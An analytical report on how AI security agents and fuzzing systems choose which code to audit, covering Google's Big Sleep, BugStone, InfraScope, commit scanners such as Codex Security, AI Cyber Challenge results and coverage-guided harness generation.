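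This comparison favours the agent. AFL changes its inputs more or less blindly, and SQLite rejects most of the results because they aren't valid SQL. The budget of 150 CPU-hours was also modest, about six days on one processor core. A general-purpose fuzzer had trouble with this bug, but one designed to generate valid SQL might have done much better. The Big Sleep team itself thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent at finding vulnerabilities.

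### Big Sleep in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about. SQLite corrupted memory when a query contained more aggregate terms, such as sums and counts, than there were columns available for them. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-6965 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that the agent found it "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence", the company's group that tracks attackers.

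A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but couldn't tell which flaw it was. The group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Google declined to describe the indicators. SecurityWeek also asked for technical details, without success (*Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*).

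It is hard to judge how much the indicators helped. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writes that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code. If the agent also worked from two versions, it may have needed to read only the differences and the code around them. But Joyce was describing a human's task, so this is only a clue. Even if the indicators contained nothing about the flaw's location, the team knew from them that an unknown flaw existed, which it would not have known in an ordinary audit. That knowledge is a good reason to keep running an agent after its first attempts fail.

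Google published 20 more findings in August 2025, after what one of its executives called a large-scale run. They affected software including a multimedia framework, printer filters, an embeddable JavaScript engine and the database Redis. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the agent found and reproduced each bug without human intervention, but doesn't say who chose the projects or whether the agent started from past bugs.

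Some of the code Big Sleep searched was obscure. It's FOSS describes a finding in FFmpeg's decoder for a LucasArts video format, which affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game. An attacker can choose which format to send, so old decoders can still be worth auditing wherever programs leave them enabled. But the resulting reports also create work for maintainers. In August 2025, FFmpeg maintainer Niedermayer (2025) listed Big Sleep's reports among a stream of security issues that had helped delay the project's next release.

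The fullest recent account, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), says that Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code during 2025. By July 2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender, another of Google's AI security tools, were running every 24 hours on all code changes to Chrome. In May, they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Checking every change removes the need to choose which ones to check, but an agent must still decide how far to follow each change's effects.

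In early 2026, the Chrome team also built a separate Gemini scaffold to search the wider codebase. It found, among other bugs, a flaw more than 13 years old that could let a compromised web-page process trick the browser into reading local files. The team later gave the scaffold a knowledge base of all Chrome's past CVEs and its entire commit history, so an agent can draw on thousands of past mistakes instead of a single starting bug. Google doesn't say how the scaffold distributes its searches across Chrome's files, or how many of its discoveries resembled an earlier bug. It says fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the codebase.

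Another team at Google, in its security company Mandiant, has disclosed more about how it chooses targets. Its system starts from a threat model rather than a known bug. An agent writes the threat model and marks the parts of the codebase to skip, and a person reviews this before the search continues. Other agents then go through every remaining file to find where user input enters. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the system found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days while Mandiant was investigating stolen corporate code. Private company code has probably had far less outside testing than SQLite, so this rate is weak evidence about which method is better.

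### Turning one fix into a rule

Researchers have since published variant searches with much better records of their attempts and results. In BugStone, a system by Wu, Xiao and colleagues, a model reads a fix and writes a short rule, such as "check this function's result before using it". A static analyzer then lists every place in the program that uses the same function, and a model checks each one against the rule. For the Linux queue macro, the analyzer found 197 places and the model flagged 10. People confirmed that four broke the rule, and three of those had the original bug.

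The team then applied 135 rules to the whole kernel. The static analyzer picked out 148,664 pieces of code, and the model flagged 22,568 of them. People checked a random sample of 400 flagged pieces and confirmed 246, or about 62%. If the sample is representative, the kernel contains nearly 14,000 real violations.

Most of the 246 probably aren't vulnerabilities. Only 22 could make the kernel use an invalid pointer, while 80 could leak memory or other resources and 85 involved the wrong type of number. Others only slowed the kernel. Wu and colleagues did not establish that attackers could reach the faulty code, and maintainers told them that some start-up code leaves out error handling on purpose.

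A past bug also helps a model recognise a mistake once it is looking at the right code. Wu and colleagues tested six models on known kernel bugs and their repaired versions. Random guessing would judge both versions correctly 25% of the time, and only one model beat that without a rule or an example fix. With the rule, Llama 4 judged both correctly in 79% of pairs. Models given the original fix instead of a rule were less accurate and needed about two and a half times as much input. Sun and Meng's models, which had no such rule, scored at most 42% on their Python flaws, though a missing check on a function's result is probably easier to spot than a subtle permission error.

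Llama 4's precision fell from 92% in this test to 62% in the kernel. Most of the drop may be because bugs were rarer in the kernel code than in the test, where half of the functions were faulty. If a tenth of the kernel code that the analyzer picked out were faulty, a model with the same error rates as in the test would flag about 15% of it, with a precision of about 57%. Llama 4 actually flagged 15%, with a precision of 62%.

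### Finding the same mistake in another project

BugStone looks for uses of a particular function, so it can miss the same mistake in a project that does the same job without that function. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in software for training and running AI models. A known flaw in LlamaFactory, a training program, let users load a model file that could run an attacker's code. A similar program, ms-swift, had the same flaw, but it passed the file's location through a typed command instead of a function call. A search that followed only function calls could have missed the connection.

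Their system, InfraScope, chooses which projects to audit and which code to inspect first in each. It ranks projects by how closely their purpose, users, modules and dependencies match those of the project with the known bug. Within each chosen project, it starts with modules that do the same job as the vulnerable ones, then moves to modules that call those or are called by them, and finally to the rest. One agent inspects the code in this order, and a second tries to confirm the first agent's findings.

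Dong and colleagues tested InfraScope with eight known bugs and a pool of 20 projects. They compared it with Claude Code, which received the type of each bug and the path that the attacker's data took, but no order in which to search:

| System | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Precision | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 77% | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 39% | 384 million |

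Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Both systems ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so choosing where to look first seems to have greatly reduced how much the model read without helping it find more bugs. Some of InfraScope's higher precision must come from its confirmation step, which removes false alarms after the search.

Both systems missed most of the known flaws. The three tools in the study, including one based on static analysis, together reported 69 real flaws, of which InfraScope found 35% and Claude Code 36%. The true shares are probably lower, because the total excludes flaws that no tool reported. Dong and colleagues attribute InfraScope's misses mainly to code it never inspected. In a voice-cloning program with many similar input forms, for example, it used up its three rounds before opening the relevant files. When given more rounds, it reported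 those flaws by the eighth, at about three times the cost.

A poor map of the project can also lead an agent to search the wrong code. When Dong and colleagues started from a known flaw in the AI assistant OpenClaw and searched the rest of the program for variants, the agent found two and then moved on to irrelevant modules, because InfraScope's categories didn't suit OpenClaw. It found a third flaw only after a person corrected the map. Across all these tests, InfraScope found more than 20 zero-days, of which maintainers have acknowledged 11.

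### Searching with many past bugs at once

A single starting bug limits a search to one kind of mistake. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) removed this limit by extending BugStone to bugs from many projects and programming languages. They began with 19,325 serious CVEs, found 2,710 of the commits that fixed them, and turned those commits into 1,033 rules. Their system, BugStone-E2E, searches a program for every function or operation named in a rule, discards places that simple checks show to be safe, and has a model judge the rest.

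They tested it on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and counted how many of 64 vulnerabilities disclosed later each system could find:

| System | Model | Later-disclosed flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | GPT-5 mini | 33 (52%) |
| OpenAI's security scaffold | GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) |
| Anthropic's security scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) |
| Visa's security scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) |

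BugStone-E2E did best, even though it used by far the smallest model. A simple search for matching code, not a person or a model, selected 6,099 places in wolfSSL to examine, so the model only had to answer a narrow question about each. This is good evidence that past bugs can guide a search through unfamiliar code, but better targeting may not fully explain the result. The other scaffolds ran on their default settings, and BugStone-E2E may have examined more code. It also reported more findings than any of them.

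The scoring was also generous, because a finding counted if it named the right function, even if it described a different fault. The rules come from CVEs published up to 2026, so the test is fair only if the fixes for these same wolfSSL flaws were not used to write the rules.

Across 14 programs, BugStone-E2E reported 2,933 suspected flaws and produced evidence from a running program for 644 of them. The flaws it reports vary considerably between runs. Ten identical searches of the image library Pillow each reported between 125 and 147 locations. Together they reported 243 different locations, of which only 56 appeared in all ten searches. The system sent the model the same code every time, so the differences came from the model's judgements about that code.

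Twenty-one of the 64 wolfSSL flaws were not found by any system. In one of them, the library reused a number that must be different for each message it encrypts. Each step can look correct on its own, and the mistake appears only when successive encryptions are compared, so a rule has no single suspicious function call to match. The other scaffolds, which searched without BugStone-E2E's rules, found eight flaws that BugStone-E2E missed with both models Wu and colleagues tried.

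## Scanning recent changes for new vulnerabilities

Any code change can introduce a flaw, so software teams increasingly have agents check changes as developers make them. Unlike variant analysis, these checks don't need a known bug to start from, and most changes don't come with one. The AI Cyber Challenge called this kind of check a delta scan, and a search of the whole codebase a full scan. A delta scan looks for flaws that the change itself creates, while Project Zero's agent started from commits to look for older bugs nearby.

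### Why start with new code?

The argument for auditing new code has three premises. A change is usually much smaller than the program around it, so an agent can read it closely. New code has had less testing than old code. And if the program had no flaws before the change, any flaw it has afterward must involve the change.

There is good evidence that flaws become rarer as code ages. Google (2024) argues that vulnerabilities have a half-life, and had already observed that Android's memory-safety bugs were less dense in older code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities and nine years of Firefox's, and found that both programs became less vulnerable over time. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code, so a new function may start out about as risky as an old one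 did.

The half-life can be long, though. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open-source projects before someone found and fixed them. The average was four years, with about two for Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* (2022). If lifetimes follow the exponential curve that Google describes, with an average of λ years, then:

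share of vulnerabilities left after t years = e^(−t/λ)

| Average lifetime | Gone within a year | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Chromium) | 39% | 0.7% |
| 4 years (average of the projects) | 22% | 8% |
| 7 years (OpenSSL) | 13% | 24% |

Google says the same study confirms that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. Given these vulnerability lifetimes, that is true only if "recently" means within the past several years.

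Age is still useful for ranking code. Suppose a program has grown steadily for ten years, and each year's code started with the same density of flaws. If vulnerabilities last four years on average, the newest 22% of the code would contain about 46% of the remaining vulnerabilities, an enrichment of about 2.1. In Kawakoya and colleagues' test, ranking by complexity did worse than this at the same cut-off, and their own rules did better. The comparison is rough because the figure for age comes from an idealised calculation. The enrichment for age would be about 1.6 with OpenSSL's average vulnerability lifetime and 3.1 with Chromium's.

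These estimates probably make old code look safer than it is, because the lifetimes include only vulnerabilities that somebody found. A flaw that has stayed hidden for 20 years doesn't raise the average until someone discovers it.

The data also come from before AI wrote much of the new code. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) cites a study by the monitoring company New Relic, in which AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical runtime problems as peer-reviewed code written by engineers. The finding is some reason to think new code has become riskier, although runtime problems are not the same as vulnerabilities.

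### A mistake from 2003 that became a vulnerability in 2010

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg shows why it can be hard to say which change introduced a vulnerability. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Every entry starts at −1, meaning that the block hasn't been assigned to a slice yet. The entries are unsigned 16-bit numbers, so the computer stores −1 as 65,535, but FFmpeg's count of slices can go higher than that. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is also number 65,535, and the decoder can no longer distinguish its blocks from unassigned ones. It then treats a block that doesn't exist as a real neighbour and writes outside the proper area of memory.

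Carlini and colleagues trace this use of −1 to the 2003 commit that introduced the H.264 decoder. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers refactored the code, reorganising it without intending to change what it does.

An agent scanning the 2003 commit could at best have noticed a fragile convention. In 2010 it would have had a real chance of finding the flaw, but only by connecting the reorganised code with a choice made seven years earlier. After that, a scan of new changes would probably have missed the flaw unless someone edited the same part of the decoder. Mythos Preview found it by searching the existing code, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000 in total and also found other flaws in FFmpeg.

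The third premise is true in this case, since the 2010 change was part of the cause. But an agent can use it to locate only one part of the cause, and the rest can be anywhere in the program.

If the lifetime figures are right and vulnerabilities last four years on average, fewer than 2% would last 16 years. But a large program can have enough vulnerabilities for a few to last that long, and a team that scans only new changes is unlikely to find them.

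### How an agent scans a change

Theori, a security company, built the RoboDuck system for the AI Cyber Challenge. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) explains that simply giving a model each commit and asking for any new bugs doesn't work. Shortening a buffer, removing a length check or adding a function can be safe or unsafe depending on the surrounding code, which the commit doesn't show.

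Giving the model all the surrounding code wasn't practical either. Reading the Linux kernel once with the cheapest model available in the qualifying round would have cost about $130, more than a system's whole model budget for one project. Models also tended to perform worse on very long inputs.

An agent can avoid both problems by looking up only the code it needs. Suppose a change cuts a buffer from 256 bytes to 128. The diff (the list of added and removed lines) may show only the new number. The agent reads the diff and notes that anything written to this buffer now has less room. It then searches the repository for functions that write to the buffer. One of them, in a file the change didn't touch, copies in a name of up to 200 bytes. Next, the agent traces that function's callers to see whether an attacker can supply the name. If so, it writes an input with a long name and runs the program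 with a sanitizer to see whether the copy overflows the buffer.

A system can first filter out of the diff any files that don't end up in the program the auditor is testing, such as documentation, tests, or code for a different kind of computer. Watching the compiler shows which files it uses.

It can be a mistake to leave files out of a diff because the compiler didn't use them. Other people may run a build that does use them, and an unused file may still help to explain the change. In the final of the contest, RoboDuck therefore ran two agents in parallel, one on the diff without those files and the other on the complete diff. Zhang and colleagues write that this broadened the search from the changed lines to all the code they affected. If either agent suspected a bug, another agent could later try to write an input that triggered it.

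Scanning only a diff also let RoboDuck use a more careful method. Whole codebases were too large for agents to search for bugs, so RoboDuck sent functions or groups of files to a model in single requests (Theori, 2025). A diff was small enough to give to an agent that could look things up. Theori reports, without giving figures, that the diff analysis produced far fewer false alarms. It attributes this to the narrower scope, but the use of agents may have helped too.

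### Delta scans in the AI Cyber Challenge

The contest's organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities for the final, 30 in delta scans and 33 in full scans. To measure how hard these were to find, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that could reach them. They made three attempts, each lasting up to six hours on 16 processor cores. The fuzzers found 34. Together, the seven competing systems found 22 of the other 29, including 15 in delta scans.

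Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems were strong at targeted detection because they could use the diff as a hint and write a triggering input directly. In two of the changes to curl, a program for transferring data, calls through function pointers hid the path to the vulnerable code, but the systems still found the flaws. They missed two other flaws in curl changes that required encrypted or similarly transformed inputs. Zhang and colleagues think models need tools to check their work on such transformations.

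The total of 15 out of 22 makes delta scans look somewhat better than they were. The organisers deliberately made most of the flaws in three projects easy for fuzzers to find, to test how well systems could repair them or recognise duplicates. Those projects contained 15 of the 33 flaws in full scans but only 6 of the 30 in delta scans, so the full scans had fewer hard flaws to find. If none of the 22 came from those projects, the systems found 15 of the remaining 24 flaws in delta scans and 7 of the remaining 18 in full scans. They still found a larger share in delta scans, even though they had half as long for each one, but these numbers are small.

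The 27 changes with a planted flaw were also small, ranging from 163 to 1,407 lines with a median of 455. An audit of everything that has changed since the last release can involve far more code. The organisers also included five larger changes with no planted flaw, from about 3,200 lines to more than a million, so that systems could look for real zero-days in them. One of these was a change to curl of more than 51,000 lines across 1,132 files.

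The systems found 25 zero-days during the final, but none came from these five changes. The changes may have contained no vulnerabilities that the supplied harnesses could reach, and some systems stopped working partway through the contest. Still, the final provides no evidence that delta scans work on changes this large.

It also provides little evidence about false alarms in everyday use, because 27 of the 32 changes contained a planted vulnerability, while nearly all changes in real projects are harmless.

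### Commit-scanning products

OpenAI released a commit scanner called Aardvark to a small group of customers in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the scanner first reads the whole repository and writes a threat model. It then checks each new commit against both, and tries to trigger any suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment. Access to the repository gives the model the surrounding code that Theori's simple approach lacked.

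In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92% of the known and artificial vulnerabilities in a set of prepared repositories. OpenAI doesn't say how many vulnerabilities there were or how often Aardvark flagged sound code. The missing false-alarm rate matters because OpenAI also reports that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, so even a low rate could produce more false alarms than real findings.

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 commits, 120 of which introduce a vulnerability, and catches 92% of those 120, or about 110. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,880 commits, it raises about 99 false alarms, and about 53% of its reports are correct. If it wrongly flags 5%, it raises 494 false alarms, and only about 18% of its reports are correct.

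Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI says that over 30 days the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about one such finding per 106 commits. Critical findings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of commits, which OpenAI treats as a sign that the tool produces little noise. But a scanner that missed most vulnerabilities would also report few, and the count doesn't show how many findings were correct.

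OpenAI also says that false-positive rates fell by more than half during the trial, and that the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how good the product became. For example, a halved false-positive rate could be 40% or 5%, depending on whether it started at 80% or 10%.

OpenAI has published a precision figure for NightFalcon, a different kind of tool that it built with the financial software company Intuit. NightFalcon looks for flaws in business processes that span several services, such as one that lets someone alter a payment after its approval. According to OpenAI, Intuit reports that 87% of the tool's findings were real vulnerabilities, which Intuit fixed, and that the rest were harmless. That is high, but NightFalcon starts from a map of how the services connect, and users can give it the rules that each service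 should enforce. A scanner that reads commits without this information may be less precise.

Commit scanners can also search older code by working through a project's history. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* tells users to choose how far back the first scan goes, and warns that longer periods take more time. A scan of the past five years would not include FFmpeg's 2010 refactoring, although the agent might still find the flaw while reading nearby code for context. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* describes separate commands for checking one change, scanning a repository, and auditing it more deeply with repeated searches of the whole repository.

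Anthropic's Claude Security first scans the existing code, then regularly scans changes "based on their risk and complexity", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026). Target selection therefore includes deciding which changes deserve attention. The FFmpeg case is a good reason not to give refactorings low priority, though a cautious system might do so because they aren't supposed to change what the program does. In December 2026, Anthropic also added Claude Security to GitHub's process for reviewing proposed changes, according to Smith's *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (2026).

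GitHub also handles proposed changes and existing code separately. It checks changes before developers merge them. For existing code, it offers a different AI scan that chooses which files and functions to examine within a time limit. It is also testing a slower, broader scan for major releases and audits.

Scanning the old code once and then monitoring changes is sensible, because removing the flaws found in the first scan leaves a larger share of the remaining risk in new code. But the first scan finds only flaws that the model used can recognise. The FFmpeg flaw went undetected through 16 years of testing, so old code is probably worth scanning again whenever a much stronger model comes out.

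## Using fuzzing coverage to find neglected code

A team rescanning old code can reasonably start with the code that earlier fuzzing never ran, because fuzzing can't find bugs in code it doesn't run. Coverage reports identify this code, and the reports for OSS-Fuzz projects are public.

### What a coverage report tells an agent

A coverage report gives the share of functions, lines and regions (stretches of code between branches) that ran during testing, and marks the lines that didn't. Fuzzers also track coverage as they run, but mainly to decide which inputs to keep changing. SRLabs, a security consultancy, points out that this internal record doesn't show which functions the fuzzer reached, so someone has to produce a separate report. SRLabs recommends region or branch coverage over line coverage, which can hide paths that never ran. For instance, a line that checks two conditions counts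 as covered even if the program never checked the second.

A model can read a coverage report as text. *Fuzzwise* (2025) describes a system that puts a symbol before each line of source code to show whether it ran, then prompts a model for inputs that would run more of the code.

Fuzz Introspector, a tool built into OSS-Fuzz, gives an agent more of the information it needs to choose what to audit. According to OpenSSF, its reports show each function's coverage, its complexity, and whether the harnesses can reach it. They also show where each harness gets stuck and suggest functions for new harnesses to target.

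### Why some code never runs

Code can go unreached for three reasons:

- **A hard condition blocks it.** A harness leads towards the code, but the fuzzer can't produce an input that passes some check on the way. The remedy is a better input.
- **It is outside every harness.** No harness calls anything that leads to the code, so no input will help. The remedy is a new harness, or a different build if the compiler left the code out. The SQLite extension in which Big Sleep found its 2024 bug was outside the standard harness in this way.
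- **Nothing can reach it.** A function may, for example, handle an error that all its callers have already ruled out. There is no remedy, and any effort spent on this code is wasted.

An agent can start to work out why fuzzing hasn't covered a function by checking a call graph. If the graph shows no path to the function from any harness, the function probably needs a new harness. But a Fuzz Introspector (2026) report on the file-decoding library Wuffs acknowledges that some functions run even though the static analysis found no path to them. Code that no input can reach is the hardest to recognise, because failing to reach it looks the same as failing to find the right input. An agent therefore needs to limit how long it tries.

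Many blocked regions also need a changed harness. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Gao and others that traced 61.7% of the obstacles stopping fuzzers to the design of the harness. For example, if a harness always switches off an option, no input can run the code that depends on it.

Some neglected code doesn't appear in the coverage report at all. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes Poppler, a library that displays PDF files. Poppler had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage, which is better than average. The Evince document viewer uses Poppler and also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, but the OSS-Fuzz build left DjVuLibre out. A GitHub researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre that let an attacker take over a computer with a malicious document. An agent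 that read only Poppler's coverage report would have had no reason to look at DjVuLibre.

Coverage percentages can also fall without any change in the testing. Shirai and colleagues examined 2,247 coverage reports for the encryption library Mbed TLS. The number of lines that ran stayed almost constant while the codebase grew, so the percentage fell steadily. A decline like this is a sign that developers are adding code without adding harnesses for it.

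### Getting past a hard condition

Suppose a program unpacks an archive only if a 32-bit checksum matches the contents. A random guess at the checksum has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, so a fuzzer could run for a long time without testing the code that unpacks archives. A model that reads the check can write a few lines of code to calculate the right checksum. The full process is a loop:

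1. Run the fuzzer until coverage stalls. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning entry in the AI Cyber Challenge, treats a fuzzer as possibly stuck when it has saved no new inputs for two minutes, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025).
2. Use the coverage data to find large regions that have never run.
3. Have the model read the code just before one of these regions and work out which condition the inputs are failing. Atlantis helps by giving the model a record of the run, including the values of variables in the deepest function that the input reached.
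4. Have the model write a program that generates inputs meeting the condition.
5. Run that program and give its inputs to the fuzzer, which makes many variations of them. Then measure coverage again.

Zhang and colleagues found that the contest's teams had models write Python scripts to generate seed inputs rather than the inputs themselves. This is probably because a script can calculate lengths and checksums or compress data exactly, while a model writing raw bytes would have to do the arithmetic itself.

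Four of the seven finalists (Atlantis, RoboDuck, Buttercup and Artiphishell) had a component for getting past coverage obstacles. RoboDuck's agent chooses its own targets by looking for large pieces of code that have never run, then writes inputs for them. Buttercup, built by the security company Trail of Bits, has an "explore" task that tries to increase the coverage of a particular function, according to the company's *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025). A separate task supplies the first seed inputs. The explore task is better evidence of how a system reaches a chosen function than of how it chooses one.

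Neither team has published a figure for how much coverage these components added. Theori reports that RoboDuck's agent could often reach new code even when its initial seed inputs had stopped producing new coverage. That is encouraging, but the gain could be small. Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities in the final, but not how many depended on the explore task.

The contest results can't show how much coverage data helped, because the systems combined many methods and kept incomplete logs. They do show that models can satisfy conditions that defeat ordinary fuzzers. Zhang and colleagues list flaws behind text patterns, compressed data, URL encoding and complex file formats. But FuzzingBrain also found flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, even though it had no component for dealing with coverage obstacles.

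The need for such help depends on the language. Ordinary fuzzers found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the Java programs' stricter input formats, such as XML, although many of the Java flaws also caused slowdowns and the Java seed inputs were worse.

Sometimes a bug keeps fuzzers from reaching other code. In the contest's version of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one bug made the program time out so often that fuzzers couldn't explore the code behind it. Fixing that bug would have let them explore this code, but no team tried to fix it while fuzzing.

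*Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) better measures what agents can add. An agent received the source code of a library and its harness, then wrote and repeatedly improved an input generator. On 4 of 7 Java libraries, the agents' generators achieved significantly higher branch coverage than those written by people.

Vikram also tested the fuzzer's usual method of keeping inputs that reach new code and mutating them. This significantly improved coverage for all the human-written generators but not for the agents'. An agent that reads the code carefully at the start may therefore have less need for this method. However, the comparison used only seven libraries and measured coverage instead of vulnerabilities.

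### Choosing functions for new harnesses

For code outside every harness, a person or an agent first has to decide which function a new harness should call.

Fuzz Introspector's *Get ideas for new fuzz targets* suggests several ways to choose targets, including ranking functions by undiscovered complexity, which is the total complexity of the code that a function reaches and existing harnesses don't. If a function calls three others with complexity scores of 30, 50 and 100, and a harness already reaches the last one, the calling function's undiscovered complexity is 30 + 50 = 80. This ranking favours functions that reach a lot of code that harnesses miss over functions that are merely large.

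The guide also recommends looking for:

- complex functions with low coverage
- names that suggest data handling, such as "parse" or "decode"
- functions that nothing else in the project calls, since these are often meant for outside programs
- functions that lead to long chains of calls

Combining these signals works best. A search for "parse" in libpcap, a library that captures network traffic, found a complex function that already had 88% coverage, so little of it was left to cover. A search for "read" in a related project, PcapPlusPlus, found complex functions that fuzzing had never run. Fuzz Introspector's *OSS-Fuzz guides* include a script that lists a project's functions with no coverage and ranks them by complexity, so an agent can get a first shortlist without spending anything on a model.

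These methods aim to test more code, which does not necessarily find more vulnerabilities. In Kawakoya and colleagues' test, ranking by complexity gave an enrichment of only 1.4. None of the signals shows whether an attacker's data can reach the function in normal use. A harness that calls an internal function directly may crash it with values the real program would never pass, and such a crash may not matter.

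Google (2024) reports the largest published results from AI-written harnesses. Its system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, has a model write a harness, correct any compilation errors, run the harness briefly and fix obvious mistakes. The harness then runs for longer, and the model examines any crashes. To stop the model from inventing details, Google gives it the project's function and type definitions, examples of where the code uses them, and existing tests.

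The new harnesses ran more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier ones had missed, across 272 C and C++ projects. The average gain was about 1,360 lines per project, but in one project coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. Fuzzing with these harnesses uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

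There was roughly one vulnerability for every 14,000 newly covered lines, but this isn't a vulnerability rate for neglected code, because at least one of the bugs, in the JSON library cJSON, was in a function that already had its own human-written harness. Google's account is mostly about how the model writes harnesses, so it is weak evidence that the functions were well chosen.

### Newer work on automatic harnesses

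Models can still write harnesses that don't work or that waste fuzzing time. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026) describes models that call functions that don't exist, misuse macros, or add print statements that slow the fuzzer down. Its system, SynapseFlow, groups functions by how data passes between them, because many functions are only useful to call after others have prepared their inputs. It also writes harnesses in smaller steps so that errors don't accumulate. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) examines three earlier systems, including OSS-Fuzz-Gen, on 29 projects, then tests an improved method on 243 functions. Because the test starts with functions already chosen, it mainly concerns how to write harnesses rather than which ones to write.

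*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes a system called fuzzlab. The choice of functions is central to fuzzlab, which calculates several dozen signals for each function, including complexity, dangerous memory operations, recent changes and data from Fuzz Introspector. Machine-learning models use these signals to rank the functions, and a language model writes missing harnesses for those near the top.

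If a harness crashes immediately, reaches no new code or stalls too early, the language model receives the coverage history and rewrites the harness. The system also gives more fuzzing time to harnesses that keep reaching new code. When a function crashes after getting a low risk score, that function gets more weight in the next round of training.

CERT Polska judges the ranking by how many of the top 10, 50 or 100 functions contain a bug. This is a good measure because those functions get most of the attention. But if the training data come mainly from past fuzzing, the ranking could overlook the same code that fuzzing missed, because fuzzing can't find crashes in functions it never runs. Early runs found real vulnerabilities in ModSecurity, which filters web traffic, and in VirtualBox, which runs virtual machines. CERT Polska calls fuzzlab a proof of concept and says the language model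 works within fixed limits instead of deciding what to do next.

Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a July 2026 project in which an agent had much more freedom. People chose the compression library zlib and the class of bug to look for. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber decided that reading such a heavily reviewed library would be a poor use of its budget, so it built a fuzzing setup instead. It wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, used existing tests to guide its seed inputs, and compiled several variants of zlib to reach code that the default build hides. Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks to do the same work.

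The agent found several bugs, which were still going through private disclosure when Trail of Bits published its account. The most successful harness tested functions that zlib's OSS-Fuzz harness already called, but under neglected conditions. It put them into unusual but valid states that occur when the operating system can't accept data fast enough. The agent also dismissed a crash that could happen only if the calling program was set up in a very unlikely way, and such judgement is important when an agent writes its own harnesses.

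Outdated harnesses could also leave code neglected. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) studied the harnesses of 510 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz. It found that coverage generally fell only a little as projects changed, and that old harnesses kept finding bugs. Some harnesses deteriorated, but code that never had a harness is probably the bigger problem.

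### Is unreached code more likely to be vulnerable?

Code that nobody has tested probably has more bugs, and there is some good evidence for this. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects on OSS-Fuzz. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects. The rate was 20% in the second session, fell below 5% by the 26th, and then levelled off at about 2.2%, roughly one-sixteenth of the first-session rate. These bugs include ordinary faults as well as vulnerabilities.

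Coverage also tended to change in the sessions that found bugs:

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decreased | 27.9% | 18.4% |

If about 2.2% of sessions find a bug, the chance by these figures is about 5% when coverage increases, 3% when it decreases and 0.8% when it stays the same. Running code that fuzzing hadn't reached before therefore looks valuable, but coverage also changes when developers edit the program, which would explain why decreases are associated with bugs too. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Bugs could be more common when coverage changes partly because recently changed code is riskier, whether or not anyone had tested it.

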